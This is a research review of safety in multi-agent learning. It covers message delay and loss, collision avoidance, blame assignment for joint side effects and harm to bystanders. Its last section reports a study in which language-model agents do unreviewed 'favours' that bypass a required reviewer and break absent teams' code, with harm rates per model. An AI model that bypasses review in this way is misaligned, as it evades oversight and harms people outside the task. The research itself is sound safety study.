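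But gating can also make losses rarer. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) models a shared channel on which $n$ simultaneous senders each lose a message with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the base loss rate. At $p = 0.1$, two senders lose 19% of their messages and ten senders lose 65%.

In some older designs, the same list of numbers serves as the agent's message and as the input to its own policy, so compressing the message from 64 numbers to one also leaves the agent with only one number for choosing its own actions. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIM, a method that compresses only the outgoing message, while the agent's policy keeps the full version of its own observation.

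Agents can also estimate what a missing message would have contained. *Centralized training with hybrid execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Santos, Carvalho et al., 2025) presents MARO, a method in which a network trained on all agents' data predicts how each agent's observation will change by the next step. Each agent runs its own copy of the network. If A last heard that B was 6 metres from the crossing and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, A can estimate half a second later that B is 5 metres away. The estimates become less reliable during a long silence, because each one builds on the previous one. A's policy also receives estimates in the same form as real observations, so it may act on a poor estimate as if it were accurate.

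### Effects on task performance

Canesse and colleagues tested limited bandwidth by giving each agent a budget of 1 to 64 numbers per time step. The budget covered message size, the number of communication rounds and the share of the team that receives each message. They trained a new team for every budget, with four random seeds each.

One of the tasks, Traffic Junction, is close to a safety test. Cars that cannot see each other must cross a junction, and an episode conventionally counts as a success if no cars collide. With a communication budget of 64 numbers, SLIM succeeded in 99.3% of episodes at an easy junction and 97.2% at a harder one, compared with 85.8% and 96.0% for the best baselines. At the smallest budgets, SLIM's success rate fell slightly, while the baselines' rates generally fell much more.

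A budget of one number still allows a car to send a lot of information. Computers commonly store a number in 32 bits, which can distinguish over four billion messages, far more than a car needs to report its position on a small grid. Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that their budget ignores such details, as well as message delay and loss. They also tuned one of SLIM's settings for each task, but used published settings for most of the baselines.

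*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026) tests limited communication range on teams trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Agents passed information to neighbours, who could relay it further. In one difficult scenario, cutting the range from 9 units to 4 lowered the win rate from 95.0% to 83.8% with as many relay steps as agents. With messages from direct neighbours only, it was 77.1%. In another scenario, the figures were 98.9%, 93.1% and 90.6%. The differences between relaying and using only direct messages are within the spread of the results, so these tests do not establish how much relaying helps.

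The paper calls the same setting "communication range" in one place and "sight range" in another. If changing this setting also reduced what agents could see, the experiment does not isolate the effect of communication. Shaik and colleagues also assume that a chain of links always connects every pair of agents. In a real network, relaying messages along that chain takes time. If each link adds 50 milliseconds, a message that crosses five links arrives 250 milliseconds after it was sent.

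Message loss can ruin a policy that has never experienced it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* compares several ways of training for it. One method randomly drops 20% of messages during training. The paper's own method adds two terms to the reward: a bonus when actions depend on intact messages, and a penalty when they depend on damaged ones. In a simulated game of tag, the average scores were:

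| Training | Perfect messages | Heavy loss at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect messages | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| 20% dropped, plus both reward terms | 134.7 | 138.0 |

Under heavy message loss, the team scored 81.7 with the bonus alone and 120.4 with the penalty alone, so learning to disregard bad messages helped more than learning to use good ones. In a second task, either term alone made little difference, but using both helped more. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations often close to the average.

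This study's no-communication baseline is hard to interpret because its score in the game of tag ranged from 5.2 to 71.2 depending on the state of the channel, which should not affect agents that send nothing.

Santos and colleagues provide a clearer comparison with silence. They tested six tasks with four learning algorithms each, and drew the probability that a message would arrive at random for every episode. MARO matched or beat every baseline in 22 of the 24 combinations. Two results show how much the task matters:

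| Task and algorithm | No messages | Zeros in place of missing data | MARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks, MAPPO | −1,117 | −1,197 | −827 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

In both tasks, agents that had learned to rely on messages and then received zeros instead did worse than agents that had never communicated. MARO's predictions more than made up for the missing data in the first task but not in the second. When Santos and colleagues also dropped observations during training, MARO's foraging score rose to 0.60. Every agent started each episode with all agents' observations, which gave the predictions a better starting point than a robot would have if it came around a shelf and met another robot it had no information about. Some tasks required agents to avoid collisions, but the results combine collision avoidance and task performance in one score.

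### Safety signals between neighbouring drones

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (Galliera, Mitsopoulos et al., 2024) uses messages to tell agents about safety conflicts. In its simulated task, drones with limited radio range must form a chain of links between two moving targets. A safety filter keeps the drones from colliding while they learn where to go.

Each drone flies towards a setpoint, a position that its flight controller tries to hold. Around the setpoint lies a safety zone that the drone cannot leave as long as the setpoint stays fixed. To travel, the drone moves its setpoint in small steps. It takes each step only after checking that its new zone would not overlap with a neighbour's. If the zones were circles of equal size, they would overlap when their centres were at most two radii apart. The paper derives the same kind of test for ellipsoids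 that also account for speed and tilt.

The filter needs to consider only drones within radio contact, because any two drones whose safety zones overlap can communicate. Each safety zone lies inside its drone's radio disc, and two drones can communicate whenever their discs overlap.

The proof also assumes that a drone's neighbours keep their setpoints fixed while it updates its own. Otherwise, two drones could move into the same free space at once. Drones therefore need a reliable way to take turns, but the experiments did not test what happens when messages are lost.

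Like other safety filters, this one can cause deadlocks. To help the drones learn to escape them, Galliera and colleagues gave every pair of neighbours a signal that shows whether the filter has just stopped a move because of a conflict between those two drones. A drone can then learn which neighbour is in its way.

They trained four versions and tested each in 100 new episodes. The filter was active in all the tests, including those of the version trained without it. Coverage is how much of the time the chain connected the targets:

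| Training | Coverage | Filter interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.6% | 27.0 |
| Filter and safety signal | 50.1% | 20.5 |
| Filter, signal and penalty for interventions | 45.0% | 15.3 |
| Filter, signal, penalty and early end to the episode | 10.9% | 9.8 |

Training with the filter and signal raised coverage by about a third and cut interventions by about a quarter. Adding a penalty of 10 for each intervention further reduced the number of interventions but also reduced coverage. When an intervention ended the episode, the drones triggered the filter least and hardly did the task.

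An intervention is a conflict that the filter resolved, so these numbers measure how much the policy relied on the filter, not how often agents collided. The second version differs from the first in having both the filter and the signal during training, so comparing the first two rows cannot show how much the signal helped.

Another comparison comes closer to answering this. Drones that knew which neighbour had caused an intervention earned more reward and triggered the filter less often than drones that knew only that their own filter had been active. However, the second group also lacked direct measurements of the distance to each neighbour, though they could calculate the distances from the drones' coordinates.

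### Delay and collisions

Suppose two robots approach each other, each moving at 2 metres per second, so the gap between them closes at 4 metres per second. If a message takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the robots are $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ metre closer by then. If both can brake at 2 metres per second squared, each needs another metre to stop. They must be at least 3 metres apart when one sends the warning. A warning sent at 2.5 metres would arrive too late, although it would leave enough room to stop if messages arrived instantly.

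Simulations suggest that a team can tolerate delay up to a point and then fail abruptly. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) tested agents with a safety filter based on a control barrier function. There were no collisions in 250 runs with update intervals of up to 125 milliseconds, but at 250 milliseconds a swarm of 50 lost half its agents. If agents take turns broadcasting, the update interval grows with team size, so 50 agents with 5 milliseconds each need 250 milliseconds for one round.

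A learned predictor of the neighbours' current positions prevented the collisions in the 50-agent swarm at 250 milliseconds. With 100 agents and an interval of 500 milliseconds, it kept 91% of them from colliding. But its errors caused some collisions when delays were short. At 125 milliseconds, 0.4% of the agents in the 50-agent swarm collided when the predictor was used, and none did without it.

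Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, make drones wait before they commit to a plan. Their method builds on MADER, an earlier planner in which each drone chooses its own trajectory and broadcasts it to the others. MADER assumes that messages arrive instantly. With a delay, two drones can choose conflicting trajectories before either hears about the other's. In Robust MADER, each drone repeats these steps:

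1. Plan a new trajectory that avoids all the trajectories received so far, while continuing to fly the old one.
2. Check the new trajectory against any messages that arrived during planning.
3. Broadcast it as a proposal, but keep flying the old trajectory.
4. Keep checking incoming messages for a fixed waiting period. If a conflict appears, discard the proposal and start again.
5. If no conflict appears, switch to the new trajectory and broadcast that decision.

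Other drones must avoid both the old trajectory and the proposal until they hear which one the drone has chosen.

The method is safe if the waiting period is at least as long as the longest possible delay. Suppose agents A and B propose conflicting trajectories and A broadcasts first. A's proposal reaches B within the longest possible delay. B broadcasts after A and then waits at least that long, so it learns of the conflict before it switches. The paper works out the details for twelve possible orders of events.

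Kondo and colleagues simulated ten drones that swapped places across a circle, with 100 runs for each added delay. The share of runs without a collision was:

| Added delay | MADER | Robust MADER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 95% | 100% |
| 50 ms | 92% | 100% |
| 100 ms | 87% | 100% |
| 200 ms | 72% | 100% |
| 300 ms | 70% | 100% |

MADER had some collisions even with no added delay because the simulated messages still took some time to arrive. Another planner, EGO-Swarm, avoided collisions in fewer than half of the runs at every delay tested. It did best with a delay of 200 milliseconds, so delay cannot be the main reason for its failures.

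Waiting makes the drones slower. In a test with ten moving obstacles and a 50-millisecond delay, the average trip took 15.8 seconds with Robust MADER and 10.5 seconds with MADER. MADER avoided collisions in 99 of 100 runs, so the extra waiting prevented collisions in at most one run and made trips about 50% longer. Waiting helped much more in the earlier test with a 300-millisecond delay, where MADER failed in 30% of runs.

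The hardware trials are stronger evidence about communication than those described earlier, because the drones planned on board and exchanged messages over a real network, although an external camera system still helped determine their positions. In five one-minute flights with six drones each, MADER produced seven potential collisions. Robust MADER produced none in five comparable flights, but its drones were stopped for 7 to 12 seconds, compared with 1 to 4 seconds for MADER.

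Kondo and colleagues also flew Robust MADER over a mesh network, in which drones send messages directly to each other. In one demonstration with six drones, the average delay was about 50 milliseconds and the longest was 483. The waiting period in all the flights was 50 milliseconds, and about a quarter of the delays were longer than that. The drones still avoided each other, but the proof did not apply. A waiting period of 483 milliseconds would have covered every delay in that demonstration, but it would have delayed each new plan by almost half a second. Kondo and colleagues say that their method does not handle messages that never arrive.

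### Lost messages and why bursts are worse

If each message has a 20% chance of being lost and losses are independent, the chance of losing three given messages in a row is $0.2^3 = 0.008$, or 0.8%. A robot that sends ten messages per second sends 36,000 in an hour, so a run of at least three losses will begin about 230 times in that hour. During each run, the receiver goes at least 0.4 seconds without an update, in which time two robots with a closing speed of 4 metres per second come 1.6 metres closer.

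*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports that agents on a real mesh network received only about 60% of the expected safety messages. Each message describes the area a robot could soon reach, so that others can check for collisions. By the paper's calculation, sending five messages before a collision gives a 99% chance that at least one arrives, since $0.4^5$ is about 1%.

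This calculation assumes that losses are independent, as does *DREAM* (2023), a planner for groups of robots that gives every message the same chance of being dropped. Actual losses often come in bursts. If 20% of messages are lost on average, but 80% of lost messages are followed by another loss, the chance of losing three in a row is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 12.8\%$, 16 times as high as with independent losses. The chance of losing ten in a row rises from one in ten million to 2.7%.

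Repeating a warning, the usual remedy for lost messages, also works less well when losses come in bursts. If 40% of messages are lost on average and 80% of losses are followed by another loss, the chance of losing five warnings in a row is $0.4 \times 0.8^4$, or about 16%. In a warehouse, bursts may also occur at dangerous moments. A metal shelf can block the radio signal and the sensors at the same time, and robots that gather at a busy crossing compete for the same channel.

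*A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) describes how lost messages affect a line of vehicles. When a message is lost, a vehicle keeps using the last acceleration value it received from the one ahead. A single loss may not matter, but if the vehicle ahead brakes while many messages in a row are being lost, the one behind may hit it.

Experiments have not yet measured the effect of bursts of message loss well. In the tag study, the score of the team trained on perfect messages fell from 75.9 to 54.4 on the burstiest channel. But the heavier burst settings also raised the average loss, so the test did not isolate their effect. The study suggests that the bad periods may have been too short, and episodes lasted only 25 steps. A better test would hold the average loss constant, vary the length of the bursts and count collisions.

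### When silence is safer

Not communicating is safer than using unreliable messages if the robots have a rule that keeps them safe without communication, and a lost or outdated message could lead them to break it. For example, if robot A always has the right of way at a crossing, and robot B can tell when the crossing is clear, they need no messages. If A must instead announce "I am entering" and B may enter when it hears nothing, a single lost message can cause a crash.

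The message "you go first" is much safer. If it gets lost, both robots wait, which delays them but does no damage. It can still be dangerous if it arrives after A has given up waiting and entered. The message therefore needs an expiry time, and A must wait until it expires before entering. In general, a robot should need a recent message to do something risky, and should never treat the lack of a message as permission.

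Several methods guarantee safety without messages. Some of the shields described earlier do this on small grids, and *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) does it for moving robots. Each robot keeps a fallback trajectory available, and planes halfway between the robots separate their paths. Schildbach proves that robots following this scheme never collide with each other, and demonstrates it in two numerical examples. Robots still need to know where their neighbours are, which is difficult if a shelf hides them.

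Removing messages does not always increase harm, even for learned policies. Def-MARL was about as safe in small teams when agents did not exchange their cost bounds, although they still received other information from neighbours. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested agents that shared information while they learned a model of the environment, but acted without messages. The reward on a simulated half-cheetah fell from 2,527 to 982, but harm cost did not change consistently across the three tasks. The agents in these tests controlled joints of the same body, so the result may not apply to separate robots at a crossing.

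In three six-drone flights by Kondo and colleagues, a hardware fault prevented one drone from broadcasting its trajectory. It could still receive the others' trajectories and avoid them, and there were no collisions. If two drones had failed in this way, neither would have received the other's trajectory.

A compromise is to let agents judge the reliability of each message. ADMAC, a method from Liu, Li and colleagues, gives every incoming message a reliability score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the message's influence on the agent's action by that score. A score of 0 has the same effect as receiving no message. However, a neural network produces the score, so an outdated message that looks plausible could still receive a high one.

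SLIM and MARO learn to cope with limited or missing information, but their tests do not measure collisions under message loss. Robust MADER's tests do measure collisions, but it sends planned trajectories in a fixed format and needs every message to arrive. The main open question is therefore whether a team that learns its own messages can stay within a harm budget on a network with long delays and bursts of loss. Separate tests of delay and loss cannot answer this, because a robot waiting for a message cannot tell whether it is late or lost.

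## Experiments on side effects outside the task

A team with perfect communication and a harm budget of zero can still do damage, because the budget limits only the harms its designers thought to include. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of an automated car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but which drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks the people on the pavement. The car breaks no rule, and driving fast through puddles is optimal for it because its objective is to minimise travel time.

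The survey gives three reasons why designers miss such effects: many are hard to foresee, robots are used in different places from where they are tested, and people differ in what bothers them. Damage that does not interrupt the task is especially easy to overlook because the robot still seems to perform normally.

Testing each robot separately, however thoroughly, can miss side effects that robots cause together. Suppose a robot with a large shelf drives through a narrow staff corridor and leaves just enough room for a person to squeeze past. Two such robots side by side leave no room, so staff cannot get through, even though the robots never touch each other or anyone else. A rule against blocking the corridor does not help if the designer checks it one robot at a time, because each robot passes on its own.

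### Dividing the blame for joint harm

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) developed RECON, a method for this kind of harm. They assume that each robot's movements depend only on its own actions, and that the team's task reward is the sum of the robots' individual rewards. Planning the task then splits into one small problem per robot, which avoids the hardness results for general teams. These assumptions also exclude robots that push a box together or get in each other's way.

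The model has two ranked objectives. Each robot puts its task first, and reduces side effects only as far as the task allows. A number called the slack sets how much task performance a robot may give up. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, had used ranked objectives with slack for side effects before. RECON applies them to a team as follows:

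1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores the others.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for side effects that these plans produce together. If the penalty is below a chosen tolerance, the method stops.
3. A second central program divides the penalty in each joint state among the robots.
4. Some or all of the robots plan again, with their share of the penalty as the second objective.

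The third step asks how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had acted differently. Robot $i$'s share in state $s$ is

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \tfrac12\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big).$$

Here $R_N(s)$ is the joint penalty, $R_N^*$ is the largest possible penalty and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The minimum covers the reachable states $s'$ that differ from $s$ only in features that robot $i$ controls and that matter for the harm. In the corridor, the relevant feature is what the robot carries. Moving the robot elsewhere does not count as an alternative, because its position alone gives no information about the effect of several large shelves.

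In a made-up example, two large shelves in the corridor carry a penalty of 10, the largest possible, while one large shelf carries none. Robots A and B each brought a large shelf but could have brought a small one, so either could have reduced the penalty to zero. Ignoring $\epsilon$, both have $b = \tfrac12(10+10) = 10$, so each gets a share of 5.

Now suppose B has to carry its large shelf all day. B could not have changed anything, so $b_B = \tfrac12(10+0) = 5$, while $b_A$ is still 10. A's share is $\tfrac{10}{15}\times 10 \approx 6.7$ and B's is about 3.3. B gets a third of the blame for something it could not prevent, which looks like a flaw in the formula.

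The constant $R_N^*$ causes this, but it is also useful. Suppose a third robot is in the corridor, which any two large shelves are enough to block. No robot could have cleared the way alone, so a rule based only on the difference each robot makes would assign no blame, and no robot would change its behavior. RECON gives each robot an equal share of the blame, 3.3.

Suppose that in step 4 the corridor takes 10 time steps and a detour takes 12, and each robot can give up at most two steps per decision. Robot A has a penalty of at least 5 in the corridor and none on the detour, so it takes the detour and the staff can get past. Replanning only A, the robot with the largest share, prevents the harm and loses the team two steps. If B also replans, it takes the detour too, and the team loses four steps without preventing any more harm.

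One weakness is that A will take the detour even when the corridor is empty. In the warehouse model, a robot's state includes its own position and shelf but nothing about other robots, so A's penalty applies whether or not B is in the corridor. Waiting for B to leave would be better, but A would have to see B or hear from it to know when it had left.

Researchers have other ways to divide responsibility. Shapley values average an agent's contribution over all possible groups of the other agents, and a team of 25 has more than 33 million groups. Triantafyllou et al. (2025), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use them to trace how one agent's action affected the outcome through other agents' reactions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines causes and responsibility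 for teams with partial observations. Both methods explain an outcome after it happens, whereas RECON uses the shares of responsibility to change the robots' plans.

RECON's monitor needs a penalty function, which a designer writes or the monitor learns from human feedback, so RECON does not discover unknown kinds of harm. But people can supply this function after deployment, once the staff have complained, without redesigning the robots' original task.

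### What replanning achieved

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON on three simulated tasks, with five maps each. Underwater robots collected chemical samples and could damage coral when several carried samples close to it. In a kitchen, some robots cooked soup while others dealt with smelly waste, which had to stay away from the food. Warehouse robots carried shelves through narrow corridors that people also used.

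Rustagi and Saisubramanian compared RECON with the original plans, with a "difference reward" that measures the effect of removing one agent, and with a version of the considerate objective described below. With 25 robots, they replanned between 10% and 100% of the team, starting with the robots assigned the most blame. Replanning a minority of the robots reduced the penalty considerably. In the main comparison, which varied the team size, half of the robots replanned, and RECON had a lower penalty than the other methods at every size. Replanning the whole team reduced the penalty further, but they consider that impractical for large systems. Even with the whole team replanned, some harm remained in certain cases because the task took priority.

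The paper shows the simulated penalties only in graphs and gives no number for lost task performance. Computing the plans for 100 robots took about 4 minutes in the underwater task, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

The penalty formula also fits the stated problem poorly. For each harmful feature, the penalty is proportional to $\log(\alpha N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of robots with that feature and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With $\alpha=1$, a single robot incurs 63% of the penalty for two, and for any positive $\alpha$ the share is at least half. Rustagi and Saisubramanian chose the logarithm because an eleventh robot adds little harm in a corridor that ten already block. But they also assume that robots acting alone do little or no damage, whereas the formula adds the largest penalty for the first robot. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about harm that arises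 only when robots act together.

They also ran the underwater task with two small wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable:

| Method | States with side effects (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Original plans | 40.3% (5.4) |
| Difference reward | 38.9% (6.7) |
| Considerate objective | 46.8% (4.8) |
| RECON, extended to unseen states | 10.3% (5.3) |

RECON's advantage here is several times the spread of the results. The considerate objective did worse than the original plans by only slightly more than one standard deviation, so this difference may be due to chance.

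### Counting the effect on others

A list of harms always risks leaving something out. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for leaving others in a good position. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, its total reward is its own reward times a weight $\alpha_1$, plus

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

$V(s')$ is the return that another person or agent can expect from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ describes them correctly. A robot that leaves a shelf in the corridor lowers this sum for everyone who needs to pass, even if no designer anticipated blocked corridors.

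Alamdari and colleagues also adapted the formula to agents that act at the same time. In their test, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. The first agent learned, while the second followed a fixed policy. Each time step cost 1, and the weight on the first agent's own reward was 1:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return | What the first agent does |
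|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent go first |

When the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 and the second agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight on the second agent's gain exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first only changes which agent waits. The first loses 8 and the second gains 8, so this is worthwhile only at weights above 1.

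This objective can fail to prevent harm that agents cause jointly, because one agent learns while the others' policies stay fixed. In the corridor with three large shelves, no robot can help the staff by leaving alone, so even a very considerate robot has no reason to leave. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also object that the approach cannot prevent side effects when several agents have to change their behavior.

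The designer also has to decide whose welfare counts and how much. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with a garden on the shortest path to an exit. Its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. The learning agent walks through the garden if the owner's welfare has no weight, and goes around if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, the agent loses 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer path. The fence causes a total loss of more than 50 to prevent a loss of 20, but the agent builds it because the weight of 10 makes the owner's loss count as 200.

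The agent's behaviour also depends on how people's interests are combined. In another example, agents take turns playing with a doll. An agent that maximises the average return puts the doll close to most of them, while one that maximises the lowest return puts it where the farthest agent can reach it more easily. An agent that loses reward for making anyone worse off but gains none for making anyone better off leaves the doll where it was.

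Designers supply all these weights, and they also need estimates of other people's returns. The people in the corridor have no say in either unless someone asks them. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing as sources for these estimates, but did not test any of them. They acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If one department scores a delay as 1 and another scores the same delay as 100, equal weights favour the second department a hundredfold.

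### Reading a curve of performance against harm

A plot of task performance against harm shows which choices are available before anyone picks a weight. Consider four made-up plans for the two robots with large shelves:

| Plan | Deliveries per shift | Minutes the corridor is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the corridor | 10 | 20 |
| Switch to the detour at noon | 8 | 10 |
| Switch every hour | 7.5 | 12 |
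| Both use the detour | 7 | 0 |

A plan is dominated if another plan is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Switching every hour is dominated by switching at noon, so nobody who cares only about these two measures should choose it. The other three plans form the curve, and choosing among them requires judging how much a blocked minute matters.

Many experimenters instead subtract a penalty $w$ for every blocked minute and report the result for one value of $w$. This gives only one point on the curve, and some points can't be found with any value of $w$. For example, switching at noon scores $8-10w$, which beats the corridor plan's $10-20w$ only if $w$ is above 0.2 and the detour plan's 7 only if $w$ is below 0.1, so no weight makes it the best plan. An experimenter who tried every weight would see the team jump from 20 blocked minutes to none and might conclude that no plan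 existed in between.

Ranked objectives can find the missing plan. If the team may lose up to two deliveries, it chooses among the plans with at least eight, and switching at noon blocks the corridor for the shortest time. If it may lose only one, it stays in the corridor, and if it may lose up to three, it takes the detour. Raising this allowance step by step traces the whole trade-off curve between deliveries and blocked time. Setting an upper limit on blocked minutes also works.

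The robots can also use a shared coin, as at the crossing, and toss it each morning to choose the day's route. They then average 8.5 deliveries and 10 blocked minutes a day, which is better than switching at noon, but the staff have 20 blocked minutes on half of the days.

The workshop results show a different problem with testing a single weight. An experimenter who tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 would get the same policy each time and might think the weight made no difference, even though the second agent would have lost another 90 points at a weight of 0.01.

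*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) tests different limits on how much task value robots may give up to avoid side effects. In one simulated task, robots that pushed boxes at the same time on certain floors made a loud noise, and in the other, painting robots congested narrow corridors. Neighbouring robots exchange messages at every step. Each robot lists the actions that stay within its limit, and the group picks the combination with the lowest expected penalty. With six box-pushing robots, this method removed about 60% of the side effects while the robots kept at least 90% of their task value. Robots that split the joint penalty equally and did not communicate removed about 50% and lost more task value.

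The allowed loss is a poor measure of the actual loss. To keep the total within its limit, the method permits only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the allowance at each decision. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.95, an allowance of 40% permits a loss of 2% at any one decision, so a robot may reject a worthwhile detour that would lose more than that at once. In the painting task, coordination tended to beat the version without communication only at allowances above 40%, yet the robots lost less than 5% of their task value. A curve should therefore show the actual loss.

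In a further comparison on the box-pushing task, Choudhury and colleagues set the allowance to 100% and reported the average task value that each method gave up:

| Robots | With coordination | No communication, equal shares | Individual penalties supplied in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 2.6% | 9.5% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 35.9% | 45.7% | 26.4% |

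Coordination removed the most side effects in every row, up to 90% with seven robots, so it dominates the version without communication. The last method removed the fewest side effects but lost the least in three of the four rows, so in those rows it offers a different tradeoff. Coordination dominates it only with six robots. The seven robots worked on larger grids, so their heavy losses may have little to do with team size.

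The averages also don't show how the loss is divided among the robots. In the team of four without communication, one robot lost 21.6% of its task value and no other lost more than 3.5%.

In all these experiments, the task takes priority over avoiding side effects, which makes sense when the side effects are noise and inconvenience. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn in their survey that this ranking is unsuitable for safety-critical harm. If the blocked corridor is a fire exit, the team should give priority to keeping it clear and deliver what it can without blocking it.

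### Harm to bystanders

None of the studies described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, measures how much a team of robots with partial observations harms bystanders. The study by Choudhury and colleagues comes closest, with a penalty of 5 when more than one robot enters a corridor and 10 when a person is nearby. But the simulated person has no goal and loses nothing, and the experimenters chose the size of the penalty that the robots learned to reduce.

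In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured a bystander's loss of empowerment, though with a single assistant instead of a team. On a five-by-five grid, the assistant moves boxes to help a user while the bystander pursues its own goals. Empowerment here means how strongly the bystander's actions affect the state of the grid three steps later. It is high when the bystander can walk in four directions and falls to zero when boxes surround it, because every action then leads to the same result.

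The experiments used 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant and compared a trained assistant with one that acted at random. Training reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96% of layouts. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. When this assistant tried to help the user reach an inferred goal, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts, often by freezing them. When it tried to increase the user's empowerment, it disempowered the bystander in 27%. Greater abilities did not always lead to more harm, but they made the choice of objective matter more.

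Some of this harm depends on the basis for comparison. In one layout, the bystander starts boxed into a corner and the trained assistant leaves it there. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises an agent only for making things worse than if it had done nothing, so it would not count leaving the bystander in the corner as harm.

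Yang and colleagues also tested an objective that gives the user and the bystander equal weight, using 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for choosing the weights, and that their grids may not reflect features of real settings such as partial observability.

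Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates pollution from one agent and finds that a subsidy reduces it. Two studies of language-model agents do measure harm to outsiders. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) counts animals that tractor crews run over, though each death follows from one driver's decision. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measures damage to absent teams.

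Partial observability would make such harm harder both to learn about and to avoid. If A cannot see whether B is in the corridor, it can learn only an average penalty for every trip from the staff's complaints, just as a learned barrier function averages over situations that look alike. Depending on its slack, A will then either avoid the corridor even when B is elsewhere or use it even when B is there.

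## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Damage to outsiders is easier to measure when a team writes software, because an automatic test can check whether an absent team's program still works. Researchers have used such tests on teams of language-model agents. Each agent is a model, such as GPT or Claude, that reads text and chooses which tools to call, for example to edit a file, run a program or send a message.

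*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents as a Dec-POMDP. Each agent observes its instructions, the messages it receives and the results of its tool calls. Its memory is limited to what fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Sending a message counts as an action. Harm usually means damaged work or a loss to someone who isn't present, such as a patient who loses an appointment.

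Three studies from 2026 examine failures in teams of language-model agents. They used already trained models and changed only the agents' instructions, their feedback or the organisation of the team. A "penalty" in these studies is therefore a rule that the agents read and a lower score that they see afterwards. Unlike a penalty in reinforcement learning, it does not change the model itself.

### Favours that break other teams' work

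*The Helpful Agent Problem* simulates a workplace in which two agents share a code repository with three absent teams. Each agent may edit only the files it owns and must ask a reviewer for approval to change any other file. The reviewer is a scripted program that approves a change only if it leaves the absent teams' services working. It responds only during the first two of the twelve tasks in each run.

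In every task, one agent (the requester) needs a change to a file that the other agent (the owner) controls. Each agent earns points only for its own task. A favour is an edit that the owner makes without review and that only the requester's task needs. Offers and verbal approval do not count as favours. The owner has permission to edit the file, so a favour breaks no access rule, but it bypasses the review.

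In some tasks, called traps, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service. For example, the requester's program may need to load 1,000 records per page when the shared limit is 100. Raising the shared limit changes it for every program, but adding a separate limit for the requester is harmless. Every trap has a safe solution of this kind. The agents cannot detect the damage with their own tests, which pass either way.

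To score harm, the researchers run the absent teams' tests after the task. If a test fails, they undo the favour and rerun the test. The favour counts as harmful if the test then passes.

Across four models, owners did favours in 46.9% of tasks, and 43.7% of the favours in trap tasks were harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always found a safe solution, with harm rates of 0% and 1.4% in the two versions of the experiment, while Gemini 3.7 Flash had rates of 75.2% and 42.5%. The two versions differed only in the first two tasks. When these were traps, meaning the reviewer would reject the obvious change, later favours did less harm for every model except Claude, which had little room to improve.

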